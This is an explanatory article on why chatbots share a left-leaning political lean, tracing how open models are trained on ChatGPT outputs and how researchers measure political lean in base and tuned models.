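# The Political and Value Leanings That ChatGPT Shares with Open Models Trained on Its Outputs

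## How chatbots are made, and how ChatGPT's answers became training data

A chatbot is a language model trained to answer requests. OpenAI released the best-known one, ChatGPT, in November 2022, and Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and many smaller groups have since built their own. Most of these systems score left of center and socially liberal on the political questionnaires that people take, as David Rozado found when he tested 24 of them in 2024. A model's *lean* is a consistent political direction in its answers to contested questions, whether or not those answers are right.

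The shared lean is puzzling because the companies compete, work in different countries and mostly keep their methods to themselves. Every chatbot begins as a base model, a language model that has learned only to predict the next word of a large text collection. Base models do not clearly lean the same way, so they do not obviously explain the shared lean. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how answers can change after this stage with the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" The base model in its example gives a neutral reply, but after further training the same model gives one that favors immigration.

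One possible explanation for the shared leanings is that open models copied them from ChatGPT. Anyone can download an open model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), and many of these models learned to hold a conversation from text written by ChatGPT or a related OpenAI model. They could have picked up any leanings ChatGPT has along with its politeness and bullet points. Judging this explanation requires knowing how developers make a chatbot and at which stages they use another company's text.

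### One model, stage by stage

Developers divide training into pretraining, which produces the base model, and post-training, which turns it into an assistant. Most of them publish little about either. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, publishes its training data for every stage, which makes the training of its models the easiest to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

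Pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). About 76 percent came from web pages and nearly 14 percent from academic PDFs. Code and mathematics made up most of the rest, and Wikipedia supplied 0.04 percent. The model repeatedly guesses the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right guess more likely. For the 32-billion-weight model, base training took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors, and post-training took about nine days.

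People wrote most of those web pages, but ChatGPT's prose influenced which ones the model was trained on most. The team trained a small classifier to score pages for quality. Its examples of good text included WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations, and UltraChat, a set of dialogues that ChatGPT wrote. The team included high-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data and dropped many low-scoring ones. A classifier this simple works from words and short phrases, so it probably favors an explanatory style more than any political position, though the two may be hard to separate.

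A shorter stage, which the team calls midtraining, added 100 billion tokens aimed at mathematics, code and question answering. The team labels well over half of these tokens synthetic, which mostly means that another model wrote or rewrote them. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for example, turned Reddit threads into 5.9 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions, and Google's Gemini supplied a much smaller amount of worked reasoning. A base model from 2025 is therefore not trained purely on human writing, which complicates any study that treats base models as an untouched starting point.

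Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. The developer collects pairs of a request *x* and an example answer *y*, and the training program adjusts the weights θ to minimize

L(θ) = −E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the answer *y* after the request *x*, and E is the average over the dataset. Training makes the example answers more likely. The formula doesn't separate the useful part of an answer from the incidental part, so if the examples open with a compliment, or hedge whenever abortion comes up, the model learns to do that too. Researchers call the model that wrote the answers the teacher, the model that learns from them the student, and the process distillation.

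The chat version, Olmo 3 Instruct, was trained on 2,152,112 requests at this stage, of which 302,406 came from WildChat. The team replaced answers by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. It also started from weights already trained on a sister dataset, in which the Chinese models DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B had written many of the answers. The team filtered that dataset for mentions of other developers and for "Chinese political values reflected in reasoning chains," evidently because it thought a model could pick up political values from another model's answers.

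Next comes preference optimization, where each request has two answers, a preferred one (y_w) and a rejected one (y_l). One method, PPO, first trains a reward model to predict which answers raters prefer. It then trains the chatbot to earn high scores from the reward model, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, the method that the Olmo team used, skips the reward model and minimizes

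−E[ log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ) ]

Here π_ref is the model after SFT, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the scale. The loss falls when the preferred answer has gained more probability since SFT than the rejected answer has. The model learns from the difference between the two answers, so training does little to directly strengthen or weaken a position they share.

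Olmo 3 Instruct's preference training used 259,922 requests. For many of them, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model about fifty times smaller. For others, a GPT model ranked answers from several models. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for correct mathematics, working code and good conversation. The result is an instruction-tuned model, meaning a base model that has been through post-training and answers requests.

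### Four routes into an open model

The most direct way to collect a commercial model's answers is to prompt it. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) started with 175 pairs of requests and answers written by people. They showed samples of these to OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and prompted it to write similar requests, then answer them. This produced 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on those examples took three hours and cost less than $100. When the five student authors compared answers without knowing which model had written them, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. Alpaca's answers were also typically shorter than ChatGPT's, a trait it picked up from text-davinci-003 although nobody had set out to teach it. Because text-davinci-003 wrote the new requests as well as the answers, it also chose the topics, which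 matters for any question about politics.

Training data that contains answers from a closed commercial model is called proprietary-output data, and an open model fine-tuned largely on it is called an imitation model. Taori and colleagues noted that OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to develop competing models, and companies still disagree about distillation without permission.

A second group of developers collected existing ChatGPT conversations. Users posted their sessions on a website called ShareGPT, and LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) describes a LLaMA model fine-tuned on about 70,000 of them. The team computed the training loss only on the chatbot's side of each conversation, so the model learned to write like ChatGPT rather than like its users. LMSYS kept the dataset private, so outsiders cannot check how much of it was about politics.

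For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected conversations with OpenAI's models by offering free access on a public website to users who agreed to have their transcripts published. They removed personal details before release. The largest groups of users were in the United States, Russia and China. In a sample of 1,000 conversations, about 62 percent opened with a request for help with writing, and politics was not among the five main categories. A later release runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) excludes everything from September 2024 onward because huge spikes in traffic suggested activity that was not ordinary conversation.

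OpenAI's models can also influence other models by rating answers. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) took requests from six public datasets and had four models, picked at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool included GPT-4 and ChatGPT, as well as Alpaca and Vicuna, which had been trained on outputs from OpenAI models. GPT-4 then rated every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A model trained on these ratings learns to favor the kinds of answers GPT-4 rates highly, even if it never imitates GPT-4's own text. GPT-4 was the annotator here, and Cui and colleagues write that preference data, at sufficient scale, "reflects the intrinsic values of the annotators."

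GPT-4's preferences only partly match people's. A reward model trained only on UltraFeedback picked the answer that humans preferred about 67 percent of the time, against 50 percent for guessing. GPT judges tend to favor longer answers, and models trained on their verdicts grow wordier, so Ettinger and colleagues limited the length difference between paired chat answers to 100 tokens. None of UltraFeedback's four rating criteria mentions politics, so a political effect would have to arise as the length effect did, through the kinds of answers the judge tends to rate highly.

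Finally, ChatGPT's answers can become training data without anyone intending it, because people paste chatbot answers into web pages and developers pretrain on the web. In December 2023 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, refused a request by citing OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was "full of ChatGPT outputs" and that xAI had picked some up by accident, according to The Hindu. DeepSeek gives a similar account of its V3 base model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It says it used only ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers by OpenAI models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. Both companies had an interest in calling the contact accidental, and neither gives a figure for its extent. Still, the mechanism is hard to doubt. Olmo 3's web pages run to the end of 2024, two years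 after ChatGPT's release, so they very likely contain some of the same material.

### Different teachers

"Trained on ChatGPT" is loose shorthand, because the four datasets differ in who asked the questions and which model answered them or judged the answers.

| Dataset | Date | Size | Source of the requests | Source of the answers or ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | March 2023 | 52,000 pairs | text-davinci-003, from 175 human-written examples | text-davinci-003 |
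| Vicuna's ShareGPT data | March 2023 | About 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT |
| WildChat | April 2023 to May 2024 | 1,039,785 conversations | Users of a free public service | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%), GPT-4 (24%) |
| UltraFeedback | October 2023 | 63,967 requests, 255,864 answers | Six public datasets | 17 models wrote the answers, GPT-4 scored them |

The model text-davinci-003 was a relative of ChatGPT that OpenAI sold to developers, and GPT-4 was a later and stronger model than GPT-3.5. These models write differently. Zhao and colleagues found that the average answer is about 65 tokens long in Alpaca, 348 in ShareGPT and 441 in WildChat. The choice of teacher model also affects the student model trained on its answers. *OpenChat* (2023) split a ShareGPT collection into about 6,000 GPT-4 conversations and 64,000 GPT-3.5 conversations and fine-tuned a model on each part. The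 GPT-4 student averaged 64.5 on three chat benchmarks, against 42.8 for the GPT-3.5 student, with less than a tenth of the data. Those benchmarks measure quality rather than politics, but the gap makes it unsafe to assume that two OpenAI teachers affect their students in the same way.

One product name can refer to several teacher models. WildChat's answers come from six dated versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the share of toxic chatbot replies fell sharply after June 2023, which Zhao and colleagues attribute mainly to an OpenAI update that month. Olmo 3's training data later paired WildChat's old questions with answers from GPT-4.1. Two open models can therefore both list WildChat as a source but have learned from teachers two years apart. If student models did copy a leaning, they would share it only to the extent that their teachers did.

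Researchers can check whether tuned chatbots share a lean by putting the same questions to many models and to the base models behind them. Similarity alone can't show that the open models copied their lean from ChatGPT, because a developer that never used OpenAI's outputs may still pretrain on much the same web pages, hire raters with similar views and write similar rules about harm and fairness. To test for copying, researchers have to train one copy of a base model on ChatGPT's answers and another on answers from somewhere else, then see whether only the first moves toward ChatGPT's positions.

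## How a model's political lean is measured

Researchers have to score ChatGPT's positions numerically before they can tell whether a student model has moved toward them. They use four main instruments: political orientation tests written for people, statements from voting-advice websites, free-form answers that a program classifies, and ratings by human readers. The four usually give matching results for the direction of a chatbot's lean but much less so for its size, and small changes in how researchers ask can change the results.

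### Political orientation tests

The best-known tool is the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 propositions such as "the freer the market, the freer the people." Respondents choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website turns the answers into two scores between −10 and +10, one running from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. Researchers call this kind of questionnaire a forced-choice test because the model must pick one of a few fixed answers.

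The website keeps its scoring rule private. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, worked it out by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the resulting coordinates. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social one. Switching between the extreme answers to an economic proposition moves the score by 1.11 points on average, so a few changed answers can shift a model noticeably. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object that nobody has properly documented how the test's makers wrote or tried out the propositions, some of which are loaded or irrelevant ("Astrology accurately explains many things").

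Chatbots often decline to pick an option unless the prompt pushes them. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, therefore put each question between two phrases that asked for one of the allowed answers, and used GPT-3.5 to match the reply to an option. If a reply matched none, he asked again, up to ten times, so the final score mostly leaves out refusals. He gave each of 24 chatbots 11 tests this way, running each test ten times. GPT-3.5's matching agreed with his own reading for 93 percent of a sample of chatbot replies, but for only 56 percent of base-model replies, which were often incoherent.

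### Voting-advice statements and the stance score

Before elections, many Europeans use websites that compare their answers to policy statements with those of the parties. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (Ceron, Falk and colleagues, 2024) uses 239 statements from such sites in seven countries, along with the parties' own answers. Researchers can then compare a model with real parties instead of relying on a test designer's idea of left and right.

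The team also wrote three paraphrases of each statement, a negation, and a version with the opposite meaning. A model with a settled position should answer the paraphrases alike and reverse its answer for the other two. Six students did this fairly well on a sample of 50 statements, scoring 0.90 for paraphrases and −0.69 for negations on a scale where 1 means identical answers and −1 means perfectly reversed ones. Llama 2 70B, one of the two largest models in the study, matched them on paraphrases (0.89) but scored only −0.36 on negations, often agreeing with both a statement and its negation.

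A later study, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, turns answers to the same statements into a stance score for each of eight policy issues, such as migration or social welfare. The score of model *m* on policy *p* is

S(p, m) = (1 / |J_p|) Σ_j a_(p,j) · r_(m,j)

J_p is the set of statements relevant to the policy that the model answered, and |J_p| is the number of those statements. The annotation a_(p,j) is 1 if agreeing with statement *j* means supporting the policy and −1 if it means opposing it. The response r_(m,j) runs from −1 (always disagrees) to 1 (always agrees). The team gave the model six versions of each statement with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers for each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement.

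This example uses an invented model and five invented statements about expanding the welfare state. A model that agrees 90 percent of the time and disagrees 10 percent has a response of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

| Statement | Annotation a | Share of answers that agree | Response r | a · r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make childcare free | 1 | 90% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Raise state pensions | 1 | 80% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Cut unemployment benefits | −1 | 20% | −0.6 | 0.6 |
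| Raise the retirement age | −1 | 60% | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Build more public housing | 1 | 70% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The last column adds up to 2.2, and dividing by 5 gives a stance score of 0.44, which is moderate support. The annotations matter because disagreeing with benefit cuts counts as support for welfare. Even with them, a model that agrees with every statement would score (1 + 1 − 1 − 1 + 1) / 5 = 0.2, because three of the five statements favor welfare. The formula in the 2024 study handles this by averaging separately over the statements on each side.

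A positive score means the model supports the policy, whether the policy is left-wing or right-wing. Scoring each policy separately shows differences that a single left-right score would hide. In the 2024 study, for example, the larger models supported environmental protection and the welfare state, but also "law and order," which European right-wing parties usually promote. They had no consistent position on migration.

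### What a score of zero can mean

Three models could all score 0 on welfare for different reasons. A moderate model gives a balanced answer to every statement, and each answer scores 0. A divided model firmly supports free childcare and higher pensions, just as firmly supports benefit cuts and a later retirement age, and has no view on housing. Its scores are 1, 1, −1, −1 and 0, which also average to 0. A random model is equally likely to agree or disagree each time, so its answers cancel out over thousands of attempts.

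The score for the whole policy can't distinguish the divided, moderate and random models, but the data behind it can. The divided model's results differ sharply from one statement to the next. Distinguishing the moderate model from the random one requires looking at individual replies, because the random model's replies do take sides, though not consistently the same one.

Rozado's five base models scored near the center on most tests, and their scores were mostly indistinguishable from those of a simulated respondent that chose answers at random. He attributes their central scores to scattered answers that cancel out. A chatbot that he had deliberately fine-tuned to be moderate also scored near the center, but it did so by giving moderate answers.

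A model can score away from the center without considering the questions. Debevc and colleagues point out that a model that always picks the first option averages out to zero if researchers shuffle the options. A model that always picks "agree", however, can drift toward an edge of the compass. Random answers also rarely score exactly zero on a single test. The typical deviation is about 2 points on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis, according to Debevc and colleagues' reconstruction of the scoring rule.

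### Forced choices and the spinning arrow

One strong criticism of these tests is that they create the opinions they are meant to measure. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given the Political Compass to language models and found that ten had pushed the models to choose an option. They then gave the test to ten chatbots without pushing them to choose. Three GPT models and an open model called Zephyr never chose a valid option, and the chatbot that did so most often still failed about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, the model stressed in 95 that it could not express an opinion and argued both sides in 63. If a model takes a side only under pressure, that side may reveal little about what it tells ordinary users.

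The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when prompted for its "thoughts" but disagreed when prompted for its "view." Across ten near-identical wordings, its answers contradicted each other on 23 of the 62 propositions, and those of the open model Mistral 7B did so on 14. Changing the wording moved each model's position on the compass by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020, although both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter throughout.

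Finally, the team asked for short pieces of writing, such as a blog post, instead of multiple-choice answers. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in writing, and Mistral did the same on 23. About two-thirds of the switches on economic propositions went from left to right. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any proposition, so the format probably changed how readily they agreed with anything, and the test scored this as a change in politics. The writing prompts also told the models to take a clear stance, so the models were still under pressure to choose a side.

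Rozado replied that the models' scores were stable. He had each model take the tests ten times and measured how much its scores varied, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. The median variation was about 8 percent across all models and 6.7 percent for chatbots alone. Nearly all of his 11 tests also placed most chatbots left of center, except the Nolan Test, which rated them as moderates. He conceded that the objection to forced choices was "more valid" than the objection to variable answers.

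The two findings are compatible, because Röttger's team counted changes in single answers and Rozado measured totals. Individual answers can flip while the average over dozens of questions barely moves. Rozado also drew the phrases around each question at random, so each retake mixed many wordings and the effect of any one wording averaged out. His result is good evidence that the direction of a model's lean is stable in this kind of test, but it doesn't show that the models lean equally far when they write for users.

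A later report by Rozado for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, used four methods, only one of which was a questionnaire. The others compared chatbots' wording with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress, examined the policies they recommended, and measured how positively they wrote about political figures. Most chatbots still scored as left-leaning, though to different degrees.

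### Scoring free-form answers

Faulborn and colleagues tried to keep the questionnaire while mostly letting models answer in their own words. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic survey, and used three versions of each: the original, a rewording, and a statement of the opposite political view. They tested every version on 11 models, with ten different introductions and three runs of each, which produced 88,110 responses, nearly all free text. A small classifier, trained on 1,320 answers that one of the researchers had labeled, sorted the responses into agree, disagree, neutral and unrelated. The team discarded the third of the responses on which the classifier was least confident.

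For each political side, the bias is the share of answers that agree with that side's statements minus the share that disagree. The total bias is the right bias minus the left bias, divided by two. If a model agrees with 60 percent of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20 percent, its left bias is 0.4. If it agrees with 30 percent of right-wing statements and disagrees with 50 percent, its right bias is −0.2. The total is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2 = −0.3, which is a left lean because it is negative. Neutral answers pull the total toward zero, and so does agreeing with both a statement and its opposite.

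The scores were unstable, especially for base models. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its "opinion" and far to the right when the prompt said "please respond." Still, no model clearly landed on the right, and the tuned versions scored further left than their base versions in all three open model families. The choice of questionnaire also affected the results. GPT-3.5 agreed with the Political Compass proposition that people who refuse work should not expect support, and with the World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone.

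Faulborn and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 leaned clearly left, though the Political Compass exaggerated this lean, and that GPT-4 was close to the center. GPT-3.5 wrote about three-quarters of the answers in WildChat, so the choice of test affects estimates of how much lean a student model could have copied from that dataset.

### Ratings by human readers

Instead of using a questionnaire, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had more than 10,000 Americans judge the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Readers saw two answers side by side without knowing which models had written them, and made 180,126 assessments in all (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

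On 18 of the 30 questions, readers of both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, and Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats. OpenAI's models had the largest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, while on average Google's and DeepSeek's were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. In a rerun in late summer 2025, xAI's Grok had the largest slant, Hall writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*.

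This method tests the kind of text that users receive, and readers can react to what an answer omits. One Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and readers rated the answer as left-leaning. But the ratings measure what Americans perceive, and an accurate answer can strike people as slanted. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat often. Language models cannot yet replace the human raters, since Hall reports that their ratings of slant frequently differ from people's. They are better at the simpler task of deciding whether a text agrees with a statement. GPT-4 matched human labels on this task at least 99 percent of the time in experiments by Röttger and colleagues.

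### Wording, settings and model size

Newer studies confirm that a model's results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt and hardly at all on the technical settings for generating text. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) gave the test to four open chatbots while varying three such settings, including temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. Only one setting had a significant effect, and only in one model. Changing the prompt's wording strongly affected the economic scores but had a less consistent effect on the social scores.

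Debevc and colleagues tested each of eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of wording, language, answer format and other factors. The phrasing of the instructions, the language, the answer format and whether the model was asked to reason in free text before choosing all had sizable effects on the results. The instability that Röttger's team found in 2024 therefore persists in newer models. A single run with a single prompt is weak evidence of how far a model leans.

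Larger models tend to answer more consistently. In the 2024 voting-advice study, Llama 2 70B took a clear side on more than 80 percent of statements over repeated samples, against about 40 percent for Mistral 7B. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) made the answers steadier by showing the model 60 answers from a Swiss member of parliament and asking it to predict the next one. They defined bias as the gap between the model's average probability of "yes" and the share of members who said yes. The gap averaged 29 percentage points for the tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, 9 points for the 70 billion version and 5 points for the 405 billion version. Part of that drop reflects the larger models' greater skill at predicting people rather than a weaker lean of their own.

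Kamal and colleagues fine-tuned their models on eight datasets, some political and some not, and the models' scores shifted about as often after the nonpolitical data as after the political data. A student model's score may therefore change after training on ChatGPT's answers because of the fine-tuning itself, so the change alone doesn't show that the student copied ChatGPT's lean.

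## Where base models stand

The claim that open models copied their lean from ChatGPT depends partly on where those models started. If a base model is near the political center and its chatbot version leans left, the lean came from post-training, which is when most of ChatGPT's answers enter the training data. If the base model already leans left, post-training may only have made the lean easier to see. Questionnaires usually place base models near the center, but a model can score there without being moderate, either by mixing left-wing and right-wing answers or by answering at random.

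### Scores that look random

Rozado tested five base models from OpenAI's GPT-3 series and Meta's Llama 2 series, and their scores looked much like random answering. Base models handle such tests poorly because they continue a document instead of answering a question. On average, 42 percent of their replies matched none of the allowed options, compared with 11 percent for the chatbots. Among the chatbots, GPT-4 gave an invalid reply a third of the time, but mostly because it declined to take sides. Ending the prompt with a phrase such as "I select the answer:" helped the base models a little, because it made an answer the natural continuation. When Rozado dropped these phrases and changed two technical settings, the base models' share of invalid replies rose to 60 percent, and many could not finish the tests.

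Even the replies that counted as valid were hard to interpret. Part of the 56 percent agreement between Rozado and GPT-3.5 on what these replies meant was luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The base models' kappa was 0.41, which implies a chance agreement of about 25 percent, since (0.56 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) is roughly 0.41. The chatbots' kappa was 0.91.

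Random errors in classifying replies push a score toward the center. Suppose a base model took the left-wing side on 70 percent of questions, and GPT-3.5 recorded a random side for half of the model's replies. The recorded left-wing share would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 50 = 60 percent, so the model would appear to lean left half as much as it did.

Rozado therefore calls his base-model results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive." He also raises the possibility that pretraining might give a model a lean that shows up only after fine-tuning teaches it to answer questions, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. His tests cannot rule this out.

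Teaching base models the answer format doesn't remove the problem. Haller and colleagues got yes-or-no replies from base models by first showing each one 60 answers from a Swiss member of parliament. But the base version of Llama 3.1 70B gave "yes" an average probability of 55 percent, with little variation from case to case, and the base version of an early Olmo model answered "no" all 1,222 times.

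A base model's indecision can look like a political position. About 30 percent of the Swiss members agreed that it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The base Llama model estimated agreement at about 51 percent, roughly what guessing would give. Because that estimate was 21 points too high and the tuned version's was about 27 points too low, tuning can appear to have turned a conservative model progressive.

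### Which Americans base models resemble

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, compared models with people instead of placing them on a left-right scale. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs and recorded the probability each model gave to each option's letter, instead of asking for one answer.

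The similarity between a model and a group is the average, over all questions, of

1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answer options. W measures how far the model's probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match the group's answers. Moving all of the probability from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" adds 1 to W, and moving it two options along adds 2. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

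The four base models, including OpenAI's davinci, were closest to moderate, lower-income, Protestant or Catholic people. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, including text-davinci-003, were closest to liberal, high-income, well-educated and mostly nonreligious people. AI21's feedback-trained model, however, still resembled the base models.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
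|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model's preference for moderates is slight, at about 0.02. The tuned model resembles every group less than the base model does, including liberals. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 usually put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent, while liberals are more divided.

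Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, offer a simpler explanation for the base models' apparent moderation. They asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey, and the models favored particular letters, especially "A," whatever that option said. When they averaged over different orders of the options, the base models' answers became almost perfectly even across the choices, regardless of the model's size or the question.

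A model that has no opinion and splits its answers evenly will look most like whichever group is most divided. Suppose one group splits 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent across a question's four options, and another splits 80, 10, 5 and 5. A model that gives each option 25 percent scores 0.83 for similarity to the first group and 0.62 for the second.

The census questions ask about things like sex and health insurance, which a model doesn't have, so evenly split answers are unsurprising. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the Pew opinion surveys. Moderates, people with low incomes, and Protestants and Catholics gave the answers closest to an even split within their categories. People over 65 and widowed people, whom Santurkar's team had found to be poorly represented, were among the furthest from it. Santurkar's team had checked that its results held when the order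 of the options changed, but evenly split answers would pass that check too.

### Finishing a sentence

Base models are good at continuing text, so Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, used unfinished sentences instead of questionnaires. Tam wrote 84 sentence openings and gave them to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Some were about disputed policies, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", and others were about history, science or how to cook a steak.

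The base model took sides, depending on how the sentence it was completing began. It wrote that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege," and that Medicare for All would be "a disaster for the American people." When the sentence began with the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the model continued in the foundation's voice, praising free enterprise and limited government. When it began with the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights, the model wrote as the organization, using "we." In each case the model probably continued the kind of web page where such a sentence would appear.

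The tuned model called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and listed arguments on both sides. It described the Heritage Foundation and the ACLU as an outside observer would. The two versions gave similar advice on steak.

Tam also measured the models' internal activations, the numbers that a layer of the network computes as it processes text. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find the direction in these numbers that best separates Republicans from Democrats. A text's partisan score is its position along that direction, with positive scores on the Republican side. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores ran from −0.5 to 1.253 and the tuned model's from −0.011 to 0.388, a range about a quarter as wide. The base model's highest score came from a single prompt, on the Heritage Foundation. The standard deviation, which depends less on a single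 extreme value, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

Tam found this direction using only the tuned model. Post-training changes how a model represents text, so the direction may not separate the parties in the base model. Tam warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan positions and says that would require fitting a new direction to the base model.

Even in the tuned model, the score reflects more than politics. It averaged 0.169, on the Republican side, although the text was balanced. Tam attributes about two-thirds of that to a constant that comes from the collection of tweets, and much of the rest to a formal, list-like style that was more common in Republican tweets. The completions are therefore better evidence than the scores, though they come from a single small model and Tam judged their neutrality without outside raters. The tuned model could still tell the parties apart, since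 its own activations separated their tweets well.

### Balanced in prose, left on a questionnaire

Tam's tuned model wrote balanced text, yet most chatbots lean left on forced-choice tests. Both can be true because forced-choice tests don't allow balanced answers. A chatbot can set out both cases when a user asks whether government should regulate corporations more, but on a test it has to agree or disagree, so even a slight preference decides the answer. A chatbot that writes balanced replies to 20 open questions but picks the left-wing option on 14 of them when forced to choose would have a lean of 0 in its open replies and (14 − 6) / 20 = 0.4 on the test.

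Tam suggests that the left lean in earlier studies may be an artifact of their format. The format can explain why a lean looks large, but not why chatbots from competing companies keep choosing the same side. Free-form answers aren't always balanced either, since American readers saw a left slant in many of those that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall showed them.

Changing the question format can also weaken a lean, even when the model still has to choose an answer. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a 75-question Swiss political questionnaire and compared their answers with those of 184 members of parliament. As in earlier studies, the models agreed most with members on the left and least with those on the right. Barmettler then asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, and their votes were centrist and inconsistent across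 languages. Two models voted "no" on 83 to 94 percent of the proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. A model's opinions on general principles may therefore do little to predict how it would judge a particular law.

### A mild lean in free text

Measures that don't rely on a questionnaire find a small left lean in base models too. Rozado's report for the Manhattan Institute, *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), tested six base models. They again scored near the center on political orientation tests, but they leaned left on the report's three other measures, though less than chatbots did. Rozado suggests that incoherent answers added noise to the test results and hid the lean.

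A companion study, Rozado's *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, quantifies the difference. Models wrote about European parties and ideologies, and GPT-4o-mini rated each text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Subject | Base models, left | Base models, right | Chatbots, left | Chatbots, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political parties | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
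| Mainstream ideologies | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Extreme ideologies | −0.18 | −0.46 | 0.06 | −0.77 |

The base models favored the left in every row, but the gap between left and right was only about a quarter to a half as large as in the chatbots. Part of the difference may be noise here too, because incoherent text tends to be rated near zero.

A commenter on Rozado's post objected that asking for policy recommendations itself invites left-wing text, because advocacy groups and academics write most such documents and libertarians rarely do. The objection applies especially to base models, which imitate the kind of document the prompt suggests. It doesn't explain the warmer tone toward left-wing parties, which came from a different prompt.

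Another method is to measure how well models predict what politicians say and write. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) does this using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among at each step. Lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Lerner and Yvon avoided questionnaires because earlier work that Yvon co-wrote found that base models' answers varied too much with the wording of the prompt.

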